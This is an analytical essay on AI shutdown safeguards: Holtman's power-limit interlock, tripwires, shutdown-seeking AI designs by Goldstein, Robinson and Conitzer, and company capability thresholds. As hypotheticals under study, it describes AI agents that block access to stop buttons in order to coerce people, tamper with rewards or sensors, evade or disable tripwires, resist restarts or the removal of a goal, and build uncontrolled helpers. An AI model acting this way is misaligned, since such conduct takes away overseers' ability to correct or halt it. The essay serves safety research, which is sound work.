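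Because the power limit is checked before every step, it can deal with a jump from harmless to unstoppable between two tests, which neither people nor periodic automatic tests can handle. The check doesn't require anyone to deliberate, and it assesses what the agent is about to attempt instead of what it has already done.

It can even act ahead of a gain. If the factory agent earns 5 a step now and expects a new method to bring in 20 a step from *k* steps ahead, then

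*U_p = 50 + 150 × 0.9ᵏ*

This figure is 97 when the method is eleven steps away, and the agent runs. At ten steps it is 102, which exceeds the limit of 100, and the agent stops. A discount factor closer to 1 would make the agent stop earlier. But the agent may already have spent many steps preparing the method before it stops, and stopping does not undo that work.

All of this depends on *L* reflecting the gain. An ability missing from *L* won't raise *U_p*, but the agent can't deliberately plan to use it either, because the same *L* produces both the plan and the forecast. This is an advantage over an outside test, since a system may use an ability that the testers never thought to measure.

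The protection is weaker when *L* includes an ability but underrates it. If the agent expects a plan to earn 9 per step when it will really earn 20, the plan passes the check, and the forecast is corrected only after the agent has acted. The check also misses abilities that earn no reward. A factory agent might learn how to break into its supplier's computers, but if that would produce no extra paperclips, *U_p* does not change.

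Finding the best possible plan is usually intractable, so a real agent would settle for a good one. Engineers therefore also have to set *U_p* to the value of the plan the agent actually found. That value rises when the agent gets better at searching for plans, even if *L* stays the same, so the interlock can detect the improvement. A separate estimate that takes less compute might not reflect it.

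### How the design can fail

The agent has no direct incentive to control its stop button, but it may have an indirect one. Holtman gives the example of an agent that considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. The button doesn't work in the simulation, but the simulated people behave like real ones, who are less likely to give in to threats while they can reach a button. The agent may therefore find that threats work better if it blocks access to the button first.

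Whether the power limit catches this depends on how promising the plan looks. Suppose coercion is worth 150 to the factory agent if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while ordinary work is worth 50. If the chance of success is below a third, the agent prefers ordinary work. If it is above two thirds, *U_p* exceeds the limit of 100 and the agent stops. In between, the agent attempts coercion and the interlock does nothing. Lowering *U_max* to 60 would shrink that range to between 33% and 40%, but it would also cause a false halt whenever output from ordinary work rose by more than a fifth.

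Overseers can also remove the agent's incentive to attempt coercion if the simulation shows them always reaching the button first. Holtman therefore wants people and automated monitors to watch for any attempt to block access to the button. This brings back the problem of human response time in the one case where the power limit does not trigger.

He lists three ways in which an agent might damage its interlocks without any wish to be rid of them.

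**Other incentives.** A paperclip agent might take the interlock hardware apart for scrap metal. It might also tamper with its reward. If its reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips, the agent can increase its reward by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or writing a huge number directly into the part of its computer that receives the count. Writing in the number could also wreck the interlock software. The power limit helps because a plan to write in a huge number makes *U_p* huge, which stops the agent.

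Holtman adds further protection for the computer. One measure caps the reward for a single step at *M*, a generous estimate of honest output, so the agent can never gain more than a fixed total *B* by tampering. Another surrounds the computer and the sensor with alarms and penalises the agent by a multiple of *B* for setting them off. With a multiple of 200, even a tampering plan with a 99% chance of going undetected isn't worthwhile, because the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200*B* = 2*B*, twice the most the agent could gain.

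Builders would have to set these measures together with the power limit. In the factory example, a reward cap of 10 a step would keep *U_p* from ever exceeding 100, so the power limit would never trigger. The cap has to be high enough that dangerous gains can still push *U_p* past the limit.

The design also includes a decoy for an agent clever enough to fool the alarms. Engineers install a button that gives a reward greater than *B* and protect it with a smaller penalty than the one that guards the computer. An agent with limited resources that gets past the alarms should go for the decoy first, and pressing the button triggers an interlock that halts the agent. The simulation omits this interlock too, so the agent has no reason to disable it before pressing the button.

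**Learning failure.** An error in *L* may lead the agent to damage an interlock through an action that looks harmless. It may also give the agent an incentive that the design was supposed to remove. For example, if *L* wrongly predicted that pressing the stop button would set off explosives under the factory, the agent would have a strong reason to stop people from pressing it.

**Unsafe exploration.** Many learning systems take occasional random actions to find out what happens. One of these might break an interlock. Designers can switch off random actions while an alarm is sounding, but they can't remove them entirely, for a reason explained below.

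The design also doesn't settle what happens to other machines the agent builds. *U_p* measures the power of the agent and its creations together, so the interlock may stop the agent before it finishes a more capable helper. If the helper is already running when the forecast passes the limit, only the agent stops. The helper probably has no interlocks of its own, because they wouldn't help the agent produce paperclips. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

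He doesn't think any combination of these measures can provably reduce the risk to zero, and he recommends several independent safeguards because they are unlikely to all fail at once. This is ordinary practice in engineering, though it works best when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Here the plan, the forecast and the predicted alarms all come from the same *L*, so one serious error in *L* could defeat several of them together.

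### Leaving the switch out of a learned model

The designs in *Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman, 2021) also appear in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. One reader agreed that an agent would ignore its off switch when planning if engineers could delete "I get turned off" from its model of the world, but didn't see how they would find that idea. A system that learns its own model of the world might reinvent the idea after the deletion, or hold it in four unconnected forms, all of which the engineers would have to locate.

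The reply was that nobody needs to find it. Programmers write the outer structure of the planning world by hand, and the learning system only fills in *L*, which predicts how the environment responds to an action. The outer structure determines whether the agent can still act after a button press, and the programmers have left out any connection between the press and the agent's ability to act. *L* can still accurately model the button and even people pressing it. Counterfactual planning therefore differs from keeping the switch secret, which works only until a curious agent finds out about it.

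This is a good answer for the architecture it describes, provided that *L* treats the agent's action as a free choice, but *L* might not. Every action in the agent's record came from the agent's own computer, so a model can fit the record perfectly by predicting what the computer will do and ignoring the chosen action. Such a model would include the fact that the computer goes idle after a press, which would restore the deleted connection.

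In the forum discussion, Holtman offered an example in which *L* is an even mixture of the right model and this wrong one. For the factory agent, pressing the button would then seem to cut production from 5 a step to 2.5, and *U_p* from 50 to 25, so the agent would have a reason to guard the button. He expects good learning systems to avoid this mistake, because they favor simpler models and because random actions in the record help them separate what the agent chose from what its computer would otherwise have done. The design therefore needs some exploration, but exploration also threatens its interlocks, so it makes sense to explore early in training, well away from them.

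*tailcalled's Shortform*, discussing a similar stop-button proposal, relays the objection that counterfactuals quickly take a system outside the situations it has learned from. This objection also applies to the interlock agent, which has to predict how people would behave after pressing a stop button and watching the machine carry on, something no real record would contain. Holtman reports a strange result of this kind from simulations of a related agent, whose reward function people can update through a terminal. The terminal doesn't work in that agent's planning world, and the people there ended up physically attacking the agent, which affected how it behaved in the real world.

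In another forum exchange, about an earlier design of Holtman's, a critic asked how a system could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. The reply was that it shouldn't try, and that any press should stop the agent, because an occasional false halt is better than relying on a learned detector in an emergency. The critic also doubted that anyone could keep a powerful agent within the conditions in which it had been tested without stopping the rest of the world from changing. A paperclip factory can practically do this with barriers that keep the agent in and unfamiliar technology out, but an agent that works across the internet has no such barriers.

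### Who sets the limit

The paper does not specify who chooses *U_max*, which is hard to set because the right value depends on *R* and *γ*. If designers raised *γ* from 0.9 to 0.99, the factory's usual output would give a *U_p* of 500 instead of 50, and the agent would stop at once. Doubling every reward would double *U_p* without changing what the agent can do. Whoever controls the reward function therefore needs to reset the limit whenever that function changes, and someone could quietly weaken the interlock by rescaling the rewards.

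A practical method would be to run the agent under close supervision, note the usual range of *U_p*, and set the limit a little above it. The factory's owners would then be under pressure to raise the limit after each false halt. To allow the cheaper materials, they would need a limit above 120. If they chose 130, harmful plans worth up to 13 a step would also pass. Four modest increases of 20% each would take the limit from 100 to 207, which would allow the new method that first stopped the agent.

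Deciding whether to raise the limit takes the same judgement as deciding whether to press a stop button, but the agent is idle in the meantime, so people can take a month over it. Owners may still be tempted to approve a profitable gain without understanding it, which is an argument for giving restart authority and control of *U_max* to someone who doesn't profit from the factory.

The closest the paper comes to a procedure is for *M*, the cap on reward per step, which Holtman proposes that people update through an input terminal. He constructs the planning world so that the agent judges all future steps by its current reward function, and therefore gains nothing by influencing what people enter later. A terminal for *U_max* could work the same way, since that limit doesn't appear in the planning world.

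### What a language model would need

The paper reports no trial of the interlock agent, and the idea has attracted little discussion. The forum post about it drew four comments. People on the forum later began to call one of Holtman's results on corrigibility "Holtman's neglected result". He responded that he couldn't fully blame anyone for neglecting the original paper, because its mathematics was dense, but he was more upset about the neglect of the two more accessible papers that followed.

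A larger obstacle is that most current AI systems are built differently. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) distinguishes agents that plan explicitly, plan implicitly or don't plan, and compares how well observers can predict each kind from its inner computations or from simulations. The interlock agent plans explicitly. A language model may write out a plan in words, but it has no separate simulation from which engineers could remove the stop button, and it doesn't normally calculate a sum of future rewards before it acts.

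Holtman says that his designs extend naturally to existing systems that have a model of the world. He considers the interlock agent straightforward to adapt to systems that learn which actions lead to reward without such a model, though he doesn't explain how. A system could in theory be trained to imitate the interlock agent, but he expects the training to take impractically long. *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals, and Machine Learning* concedes that some conceivable learning systems could not support even the planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because engineers couldn't extract the parts they needed from an illegible system.

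To give a language model something like the power limit, developers would need at least a substitute for *U_p*. They could train a second output that estimates how much reward the model will earn from its present position. But developers often give a reward of 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing it, and with those rewards the estimate cannot exceed 1. Once the model could pass every task, the estimate would stay the same however much more capable the model became. The substitute needs tasks whose rewards keep rising with ability, such as tasks scored by the amount of useful work done in a fixed time.

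Developers would also need to reproduce the separation between halts and reward. If halts cut training runs short and reduce the model's reward, the model learns to avoid them and has the same incentive as the planner that locked the control room. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the training data or credit them with the reward the model would have earned. Neither method gives the guarantee that a simulation with no switch does, because a language model also learns about switches from everything it reads.

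The harness could run the check and hold back each action until it confirms that the estimate is below the limit. Because a model's results depend on its harness, developers would have to recalibrate the estimate for each harness. They would also have to recalibrate it for each new version of the model, since retraining can change both the estimate's scale and the ability it is meant to track. A limit carried over from the previous version might stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to continue, and developers could only find out which by testing the new version's abilities directly.

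## Tripwires and AI systems that seek their own shutdown

Holtman's power limit depends on a forecast that most AI systems never make. A tripwire doesn't need this forecast, because developers attach its tests and monitors to the system from outside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). When a tripwire shuts a system down, the programmers study recordings of what triggered the shutdown. They then either change the system or its surroundings before restarting it, or abandon the project.

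A capable system may have reason to evade a tripwire, just as it may have reason to disable a stop button. A small group of researchers has therefore proposed giving the system the goal of being shut down, so that it sets off the tripwire itself.

### Triggers on ability and triggers on conduct

*Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, sorts tripwires into tests of a system's behaviour, its ability and the content of its processing. Behaviour and content both count as conduct if conduct includes a system's plans as well as its actions.

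An ability tripwire runs frequent automated tests in several fields. Bostrom suggests slowing or pausing the system if its ability comes close to the danger zone or improves unexpectedly fast. The speed condition can give an earlier warning. Suppose scores normally rise by 2 points a month and the danger zone starts at 80. If a system goes from 40 to 50 in one month, it will reach 80 in three more months at its new pace, instead of fifteen at the normal pace. Measuring speed takes at least two tests, so this condition gives no early warning if the score jumps from 40 to 90 between them.

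A conduct tripwire detects forbidden acts, such as trying to send a signal or use off-limits computing resources. If a system is not supposed to want to go online, programmers can also set a trap by connecting what looks like a network socket to a shutdown switch. More ambitious monitors would scan the system's plans for the first sign of an intention to deceive.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) distinguished semantic tripwires, which refer to the system's thoughts or plans (such as plans to deceive), from technical tripwires, which refer only to how the program runs (such as whether it modifies itself). They recommended working on technical tripwires because writing a semantic one requires detailed knowledge of the system's algorithms, and most of those algorithms did not exist yet.

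A tripwire that tests ability can halt a system before it uses an unapproved skill, but only if someone thought to test for that skill. A tripwire that monitors conduct needs no list of skills, but it does nothing until the system tries something. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, a reference entry on a forum about AI and rationality, defines the term only by signs of misalignment, meaning aims that differ from the developers'. A well-behaved system that suddenly became very capable would not set off such a tripwire. Detecting self-modification falls between testing ability and monitoring conduct, because it catches a likely cause of a capability gain rather than the gain itself.

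Conduct tripwires have the advantage of penalizing failed escape attempts, as Babcock and colleagues note. Suppose each attempt to break out of a secure environment has a 5% chance of success. A system that can keep trying unnoticed has a better than 99% chance of getting out within a hundred attempts. If a tripwire catches nine out of ten failed attempts and halts the system permanently, the chance that it ever gets out falls to about 5.5%. But if people restart the system without repairing anything, they give it the same chance again.

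### Unknown dangers and false alarms

Conitzer points out that tripwire designers may not know what to look for, or how. Scores on a single test can rise from near zero to well over 50% within months, so designers can't rely on past trends to predict which skill will become dangerous next.

Bostrom suggests a partial solution to this, which is for designers to write down how they expect the system to behave and attach a tripwire to each expectation, so that any surprise stops the system. The designers then don't have to imagine the danger in advance, but they have to accept more false halts. If a developer monitors twenty expectations, and each gives a false alarm once in a thousand days, the system will stop unnecessarily about seven times a year. If a real danger arises once in ten years, there will be more than seventy false halts for each justified one.

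Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect". They see similar pressure to abandon containment in general, which they divide into light, medium and heavy according to its cost. Heavy containment might restrict a system to answering a few yes-or-no questions. They expect anyone who used it in a competitive market to fall behind, but responsible researchers might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. Light containment, such as a firewall or an ordinary software sandbox (an isolated environment for running a program), is useful mainly to groups who don't think they are close to a dangerous system. It only has to hold until they notice they have made a breakthrough.

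### A brake the system wants to defeat

Even a well-chosen test can fail if the system has reason to avoid detection. Babcock and colleagues argue that an unsafe general AI would be motivated to falsify tests and monitoring, because almost any goal is easier to pursue with more resources and less interference. Such a system might bypass a tripwire or remove it from its own code, and could certainly do so if it had full control of its hardware.

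Their answer is to divide the containment system with internal barriers that keep the AI from altering its tripwires or learning which ones exist. They accept that relying on secrecy is usually bad security, but they think it is more defensible here because researchers control all the information that the contained system learns from. That assumption was reasonable for the experimental systems of 2017, but it is much weaker for a language model trained on a large share of the public internet, where researchers openly discuss tripwires.

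Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* objects to the whole approach. Arbital was a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out much of his thinking on AI alignment. The article argues that becoming more capable helps with almost any goal, so a general AI will by default search for ways past a simple block on self-improvement. If the block is part of the AI's code, the developers are relying on code that the system would remove if it could.

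Yudkowsky prefers to remove a system's incentive to self-improve before limiting its ability to do so. Otherwise the system fails Arbital's Omni Test, which requires that it would still be safe if it became all-knowing and all-powerful.

This is a good argument against using a tripwire as the only safeguard, which is how Arbital frames it. Bostrom doesn't recommend relying on tripwires alone either. He considers them important during development but very much doubts they would work against a full superintelligence. A tripwire can still stop an unwilling system, but only if it catches the system before the system can defeat it, which is the timing condition again. Making the system willing to stop would remove this particular deadline.

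### Rewards that make shutdown attractive

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) draws the idea from an oddity in the mathematics of AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study ideal intelligence.

AIXI assigns a probability to each thing it might observe next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it never observes or does anything again. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3% chance of dying at this step. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state in which it receives zero reward forever.

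Whether zero is attractive depends on the other rewards. In this invented example, the agent can choose one of two tasks or death, and the last column shows each task's reward after subtracting 1.

| Option | Reward per step | The same, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Task B | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the agent chooses task A and avoids death. After the subtraction, death is the best option. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here death still counts as zero. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one exists if they are always negative.

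The example also shows how such an agent could be useful. While the agent can't end its own existence, the subtraction doesn't change how it ranks the tasks, so it still prefers A to B and works normally. Once it becomes able to end its own existence, it does so. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose this as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement. Nobody would have to specify a shutdown condition that the agent might evade, because the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough.

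They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a hazard, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. A further complication, suggested by their other theorems, is that an AIXI agent becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe as it survives risks, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death, from which it can't learn.

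Each failed attempt would give an agent that wants to shut down more reason to abandon that method. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that a switch works one time in ten and that it never works. After twenty failed attempts, it would see only about an 11% chance that the switch works at all. It might then look for a more drastic method, so a switch intended for such an agent should work on the first press.

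### Shutdown as the only final goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) turn the idea into a general strategy. They propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and putting it in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents it from shutting down until it gains a dangerous ability. *The shutdown problem* counts an AI's desire for shutdown as a failure, while Goldstein and Robinson try to make it useful.

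If developers are worried about hacking, for example, they can put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes, and offer the AI access to the safe in return for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off. If the AI should not be able to use the internet, the developers can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If they are worried about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal of shutdown only by learning to disobey.

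One of the three benefits Goldstein and Robinson claim for this design is that shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. Developers could define it as a fall in computing use below a threshold, and in training they could reward the AI each time it pressed a button. But the AI might come to value pressing the button instead of the shutdown, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the negative rewards proposed by Martin and colleagues might avoid this. They also concede that training could produce a different goal, such as being shut down as many times as possible.

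Giving an AI the goal of shutting down also helps avoid what they call entrenchment. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Even if it is 99.999% sure, it can improve its chances by checking again or making spares, and it could go on using resources until it was competing with people for them. An AI that seeks shutdown can't do anything further once it succeeds. It is also unlikely to be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it can conclude that it hasn't shut down.

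An AI would have to entrench itself before trying to shut down. It might try to disempower people first if it worried that they would prevent a second attempt after a failed one. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be less reliable than trying to shut down directly, because people might notice the plan and block it. They add that people who noticed could let the AI shut down at once. Their reply is convincing if the AI has an easy route to shutdown, but much less so if the developers have deliberately made every route difficult.

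Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest benefit of a shutdown goal may be that it acts as a tripwire after release. Developers don't have to keep testing for a dangerous ability if an AI that gains it promptly uses it to switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the goal gives the AI a stronger motive to develop dangerous abilities, since those abilities are useful for most goals, and they argue that an AI that uses them only to shut down would be safer anyway.

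### Manipulation, helpers and temporary shutdown

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents in 2015 because the agents would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. If the manipulation works, the AI is either dangerous or switched off too often to be useful. Goldstein and Robinson treat such manipulation as a sign that the environment needs improvement. For example, if an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its developers use what they learn to build the next version differently.

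One suggestion is a slow shutdown that first reduces the AI's computing power until it can't keep misbehaving or speed up the shutdown. An AI that wants to be shut down might then decide that doing its job is a better way to reach that goal.

Disturbing pictures are a convenient example because they don't seriously hurt anyone. An AI that found small nuisances ineffective would have a reason to try larger ones, since people are more likely to switch off a system that is doing serious damage. The claim that developers can fail safely and try again holds only if early failures are small, which depends on the AI becoming capable gradually. If it gained capabilities suddenly, its first attempt at manipulation could do serious harm.

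Developers could avoid manipulating customers altogether by using shutdown-seeking AIs only in the laboratory. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using them to check that a development process is safe, then using that process to build AIs with ordinary goals. They acknowledge that the released systems would have no tripwire.

Goldstein and Robinson's reply about helpers is less persuasive. A shutdown-seeking AI might build other AIs that don't seek shutdown, to help it finish its tasks. They argue that it would want safe helpers for the same reasons that people want safe AI, and so might give them the same goal. But it needs them to be safe only for its own purposes, and once it has shut down, it has no interest in what they do. The interlock agent also leaves unsolved the problem of how to control its helpers.

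Goldstein and Robinson distinguish permanent from temporary shutdown, which matters for any plan to repair and restart a halted system. An AI that seeks a temporary shutdown may first set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. An AI that seeks a permanent shutdown has less reason to do this, but if it expects its developers to restart it, it has a reason to stop them, for instance by damaging the equipment they would need. Routinely restarting the system may therefore make its behaviour before each halt less predictable.

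The AI might also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson admit that it is therefore not corrigible, but they expect it to be safe because it still lets people switch it off.

They also don't claim to have solved every problem of control. A dangerous AI could behave well in the laboratory to get released, or an AI might lose its shutdown goal later. That loss could happen without any deliberate change by the AI, since users will prefer versions that keep running, and copies that have lost the goal will outlast those that still have it.

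### Two sandboxes and a button

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves* gives the idea a more definite structure. He compares it to a valve that opens at a certain pressure, except that the AI opens the valve itself.

The AI starts inside two nested sandboxes and can communicate with people only through a restricted interface, perhaps a text-only one. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI approaching any dangerous ability can get out of it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner and outer sandboxes. The developers make the outer sandbox as hard and as slow to break out of as they can. They tell the AI where the button is, and that the preferred way to shut down is to leave only the inner sandbox and press it.

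Each dangerous ability needs its own exit from the inner sandbox. For unrestricted internet access, Conitzer proposes a public website that opens the inner sandbox, or shuts the AI down directly, the first time the AI visits the site or persuades a person to visit it. For skill at manipulating people, he suggests puzzles about what other people know and believe, with solutions that open the sandbox. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to. If an AI can manipulate people through the interface but can't get out, the inner sandbox is too strong.

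An AI that seeks its own shutdown but can't reach the shutdown button needs a reason to do useful work. One version of the design gives it a secondary goal of being helpful, while in the other, shutdown is its only goal and people promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job.

The wording of the shutdown goal matters too. An AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one whose only goal is to be shut down might achieve this destructively. Conitzer therefore suggests the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

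The design turns the second weakness of ordinary tripwires into a strength, because an AI that wants to press the shutdown button has no reason to hide its ability to reach it and may recognise a new ability before any tester does. No person has to judge the gain or decide on a halt, so the shutdown can happen as fast as the AI can act. But the developers still have to list the dangerous abilities and give each one a matching route to shutdown, which is the same problem as knowing what to test for.

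### The four assumptions

Conitzer's list of capabilities gives each capability a number, and one list is strictly lower than another if every number in it is lower. He then sets out Assumption 1. For every dangerous list of capabilities *c*, there is a strictly lower list *a* such that:

- **1(a)** an AI with capabilities *a*, or anything above them, can break out of the inner sandbox
- **1(b)** at some point developers try an AI with capabilities *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one (the "fair warning" condition)
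- **1(c)** this AI does immediately break out and press the button
- **1(d)** the developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI

The informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, developers never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. For a proof by contradiction, suppose they did create one, with capabilities *c*. By 1(b) they had already tried and evaluated a weaker AI with capabilities *b*, and by 1(a) that AI was able to leave the inner sandbox. By 1(c) it left at once and pressed the button. By 1(d) the developers stopped there, so they never created the AI with capabilities *c*, which contradicts the assumption that they did.

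The button automatically stops the AI's actions, but the training of stronger models stops only if the developers decide to stop it.

Suppose there is one capability, measured on a single scale. A model can leave the inner sandbox at level 5 and becomes dangerous at level 8. The developers plan to build models at levels 4, 6 and 9, in that order. The level 4 model can't leave the inner sandbox, so it works on its secondary task. The level 6 model gets out and presses the button, so the developers stop and never build the level 9 model.

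Now suppose they go straight from level 4 to level 9. No model has set off the safeguard, so they have no warning, and the first model able to reach the button is already dangerous. Assumption 1(b) is false, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The developers can be sure of testing a model between the exit and the danger level only if no step is larger than the distance between them, which is three levels here. Assumption 1(b) therefore makes gradual change necessary again. A lower exit allows larger steps, but it also shuts down more harmless models. With the exit at 2, steps of up to six levels would be safe, but the harmless model at level 4, which might have done useful work, would also shut itself down.

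A jump doesn't necessarily end in disaster. The model at level 9 can easily leave the inner sandbox, and if it has the intended goal, it will press the button. In that case the design succeeds, whereas human overseers would probably have been too slow. But the developers lose the chance to find out whether the goal works in a model too weak to do much damage if the goal fails.

The developers might not find out from a model at level 6 either. If its training went wrong and it has no interest in the button, it will carry on with its secondary task, like the model at level 4. The developers could mistake this for weakness, so they need separate tests of ability. If a model passes a test at level 6 but stays in the inner sandbox, this shows that 1(c) is false, provided that the model was not hiding its ability.

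A jump is harder to rule out when there are several capabilities. Suppose hacking and persuasion each have an exit at level 5 and become dangerous at level 8. If a developer's systems go from level 4 in both to level 9 in persuasion while staying at level 4 in hacking, the developer gets no warning, even though the average rose by only 2.5 levels. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 was a jump of this kind.

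Conitzer notes that developers who overlook the danger of persuasion entirely might still be lucky, because a model might reach the exit for hacking first and stop the programme in time. He considers a more modest theorem, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Even that needs an extra assumption, because an AI that escaped control might turn out to be good for people. The theorem is also doubtful because an AI with a harmless main goal might never have tried to escape, and the shutdown goal gives it a motive to do so.

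### Harmful routes, delay and wasted effort

In Conitzer's extreme example, an AI tries to shut itself down by blowing up the world. Goldstein and Robinson mention a stranger possibility, in which the AI regards every copy of itself as the same being and tries to destroy them all. Conitzer's main defence is to make the harmless route to shutdown the easiest one, and to add methods, still imperfect, that train an AI to change its environment as little as possible. The easy route also protects people only if the AI can reach it. An AI that is still confined but can already do harm through its interface may use that ability to get people to switch it off.

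A delayed shutdown could do as much damage as a destructive one. An AI able to press the button might first rearrange the world to make sure the shutdown succeeded, or build other AIs to check that it had really been shut down. If it had been trained to complete every objective it receives, it might also put off the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task as thoroughly as possible.

Conitzer adds that, under some decision theories, an AI should help similar AIs shut down before it shuts itself down, because its own decision is evidence that they would do the same for it. He suggests that it might be enough to specify a shutdown without help from other AIs. He admits that this worry seems fanciful for present systems, but notes that the design is meant for systems whose thinking people are likely to misjudge.

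A more practical objection is that the AI will spend all its time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the AI soon finds it best to give up and work. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is able to escape, and that if it is able, each hour of trying has a 50% chance of success. Suppose also that shutdown is worth as much to it as 100 hours of useful work. The first hour of trying is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 hours of work. After six failed hours, the AI thinks there is only a 1.5% chance that it is able to escape. Another hour of trying is then worth about 0.8 hours of work, so the AI does its task instead.

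This works only if the AI will give up some chance of shutdown to do useful work. If it puts shutdown strictly first, as the word "primary" suggests, no amount of useful work can outweigh even a tiny chance of escape, so it will never stop trying to escape. The version in which people shut the AI down in return for good work avoids this problem, because working is also a route to shutdown.

An AI that has stopped trying the exits may also fail to notice when it later becomes able to escape. If it tries them again only once a week, the new ability could go unnoticed for up to a week, and a fast-growing system could become dangerous in that time. An exit that the AI can use without searching, such as a known web address, avoids most of this delay.

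### Imperfect goals and dependent users

All these calculations assume that the AI pursues the goal its developers chose, which Conitzer doubts is a safe assumption. A language model's output depends on its earlier training as well as its instructions, and that training may conflict with them. Developers may also have to teach the goal through imperfect training, and the resulting model may behave correctly in every evaluation but not outside it. This is the most serious objection to the proposal, because the automatic halt happens only if the AI decides to press the button. Neither Conitzer nor Goldstein and Robinson report an experiment testing whether a trained model would press it.

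An AI might do useful work in the inner sandbox for years, until people depended on it heavily, and then find a way out and shut itself down. Users could return to an earlier, weaker version, provided the shutdown hadn't already done too much harm. But if a new discovery had made the escape possible, the earlier version might be able to use it too.

Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles where "either you get it right away or you never will". These reduce the risk of a late surprise and discourage the AI from spending months on an escape. It may be hard to find such a puzzle for every dangerous ability, especially one that consists of patient work over a long period.

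### Strengthening the sandbox after a halt

Assumption 1(d) depends entirely on what people do. When a model shuts itself down, its developers lose a product and have a strong incentive to make the exit harder to reach and start again. Conitzer thinks a restart may be reasonable if they first study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable continuing. He says the failsafe was pointless if they simply strengthen the inner sandbox until the model does its job.

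A few restarts could remove the protection. In the example with the exit at level 5 and danger at level 8, the model at level 6 shuts itself down, so the developers move the exit to level 7 to get some work out of it. The next model, at level 7.5, also shuts itself down, and they move the exit to 8.5, which is above the danger level.

| Stage | Exit opens at | Distance below danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
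| Original design | 5 | 3 levels | Level 6 model halts |
| After first restart | 7 | 1 level | Level 7.5 model halts |
| After second restart | 8.5 | None | Level 8.2 model keeps working |

The third model, at level 8.2, is dangerous but can't reach the button. It keeps working and looks to its owners like the first success. They may have had a plausible reason for each change, since both earlier models really were harmless. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that stops at level 6 can expect a less cautious rival to continue. Conitzer fears an arms race over who is comfortable taking the bigger risk.

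Even careful developers may reach the same point more slowly. Conitzer expects that if they deal with each cause of shutdown and then carry on, a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated will probably emerge eventually. He notes that the same concern applies to any scheme that shuts an AI down when something looks wrong. It applies to conventional tripwires, which developers can switch off after a run of false alarms.

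A stricter rule would raise the exit only as much as new evidence raises the estimated danger level. If a study of the level 6 model showed that danger began at level 10, moving the exit to 7 would preserve the original margin of three levels. If the study showed only that this model was harmless, the exit should stay at 5, because the design was expected to halt some harmless models.

Someone would still have to judge the evidence, and Conitzer asks who should set up the inner sandbox and how, but doesn't answer. As with the interlock agent's power limit, there is a case for choosing someone who doesn't profit from the system, though an outside body would need enough access to the halted model to judge whether the danger level had really changed.

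## Company thresholds for pausing development

AI companies already follow a simpler procedure than Holtman's interlock or Conitzer's sandboxes, which have only been proposed. A company names a dangerous ability, sets a capability threshold for it and tests its models at intervals. If a model reaches the threshold, the company holds back further training or release until it has approved safeguards for that level of ability.

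Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. The companies METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically plan to test their models during training, before release and after release.

Fixing the threshold in advance should shorten the deliberation after a test, but people still have to interpret the result and order the halt.

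### Writing a threshold

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposes commitments of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with the company delaying development if necessary. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire, but when a model develops it, people decide how to respond and nothing shuts down automatically.

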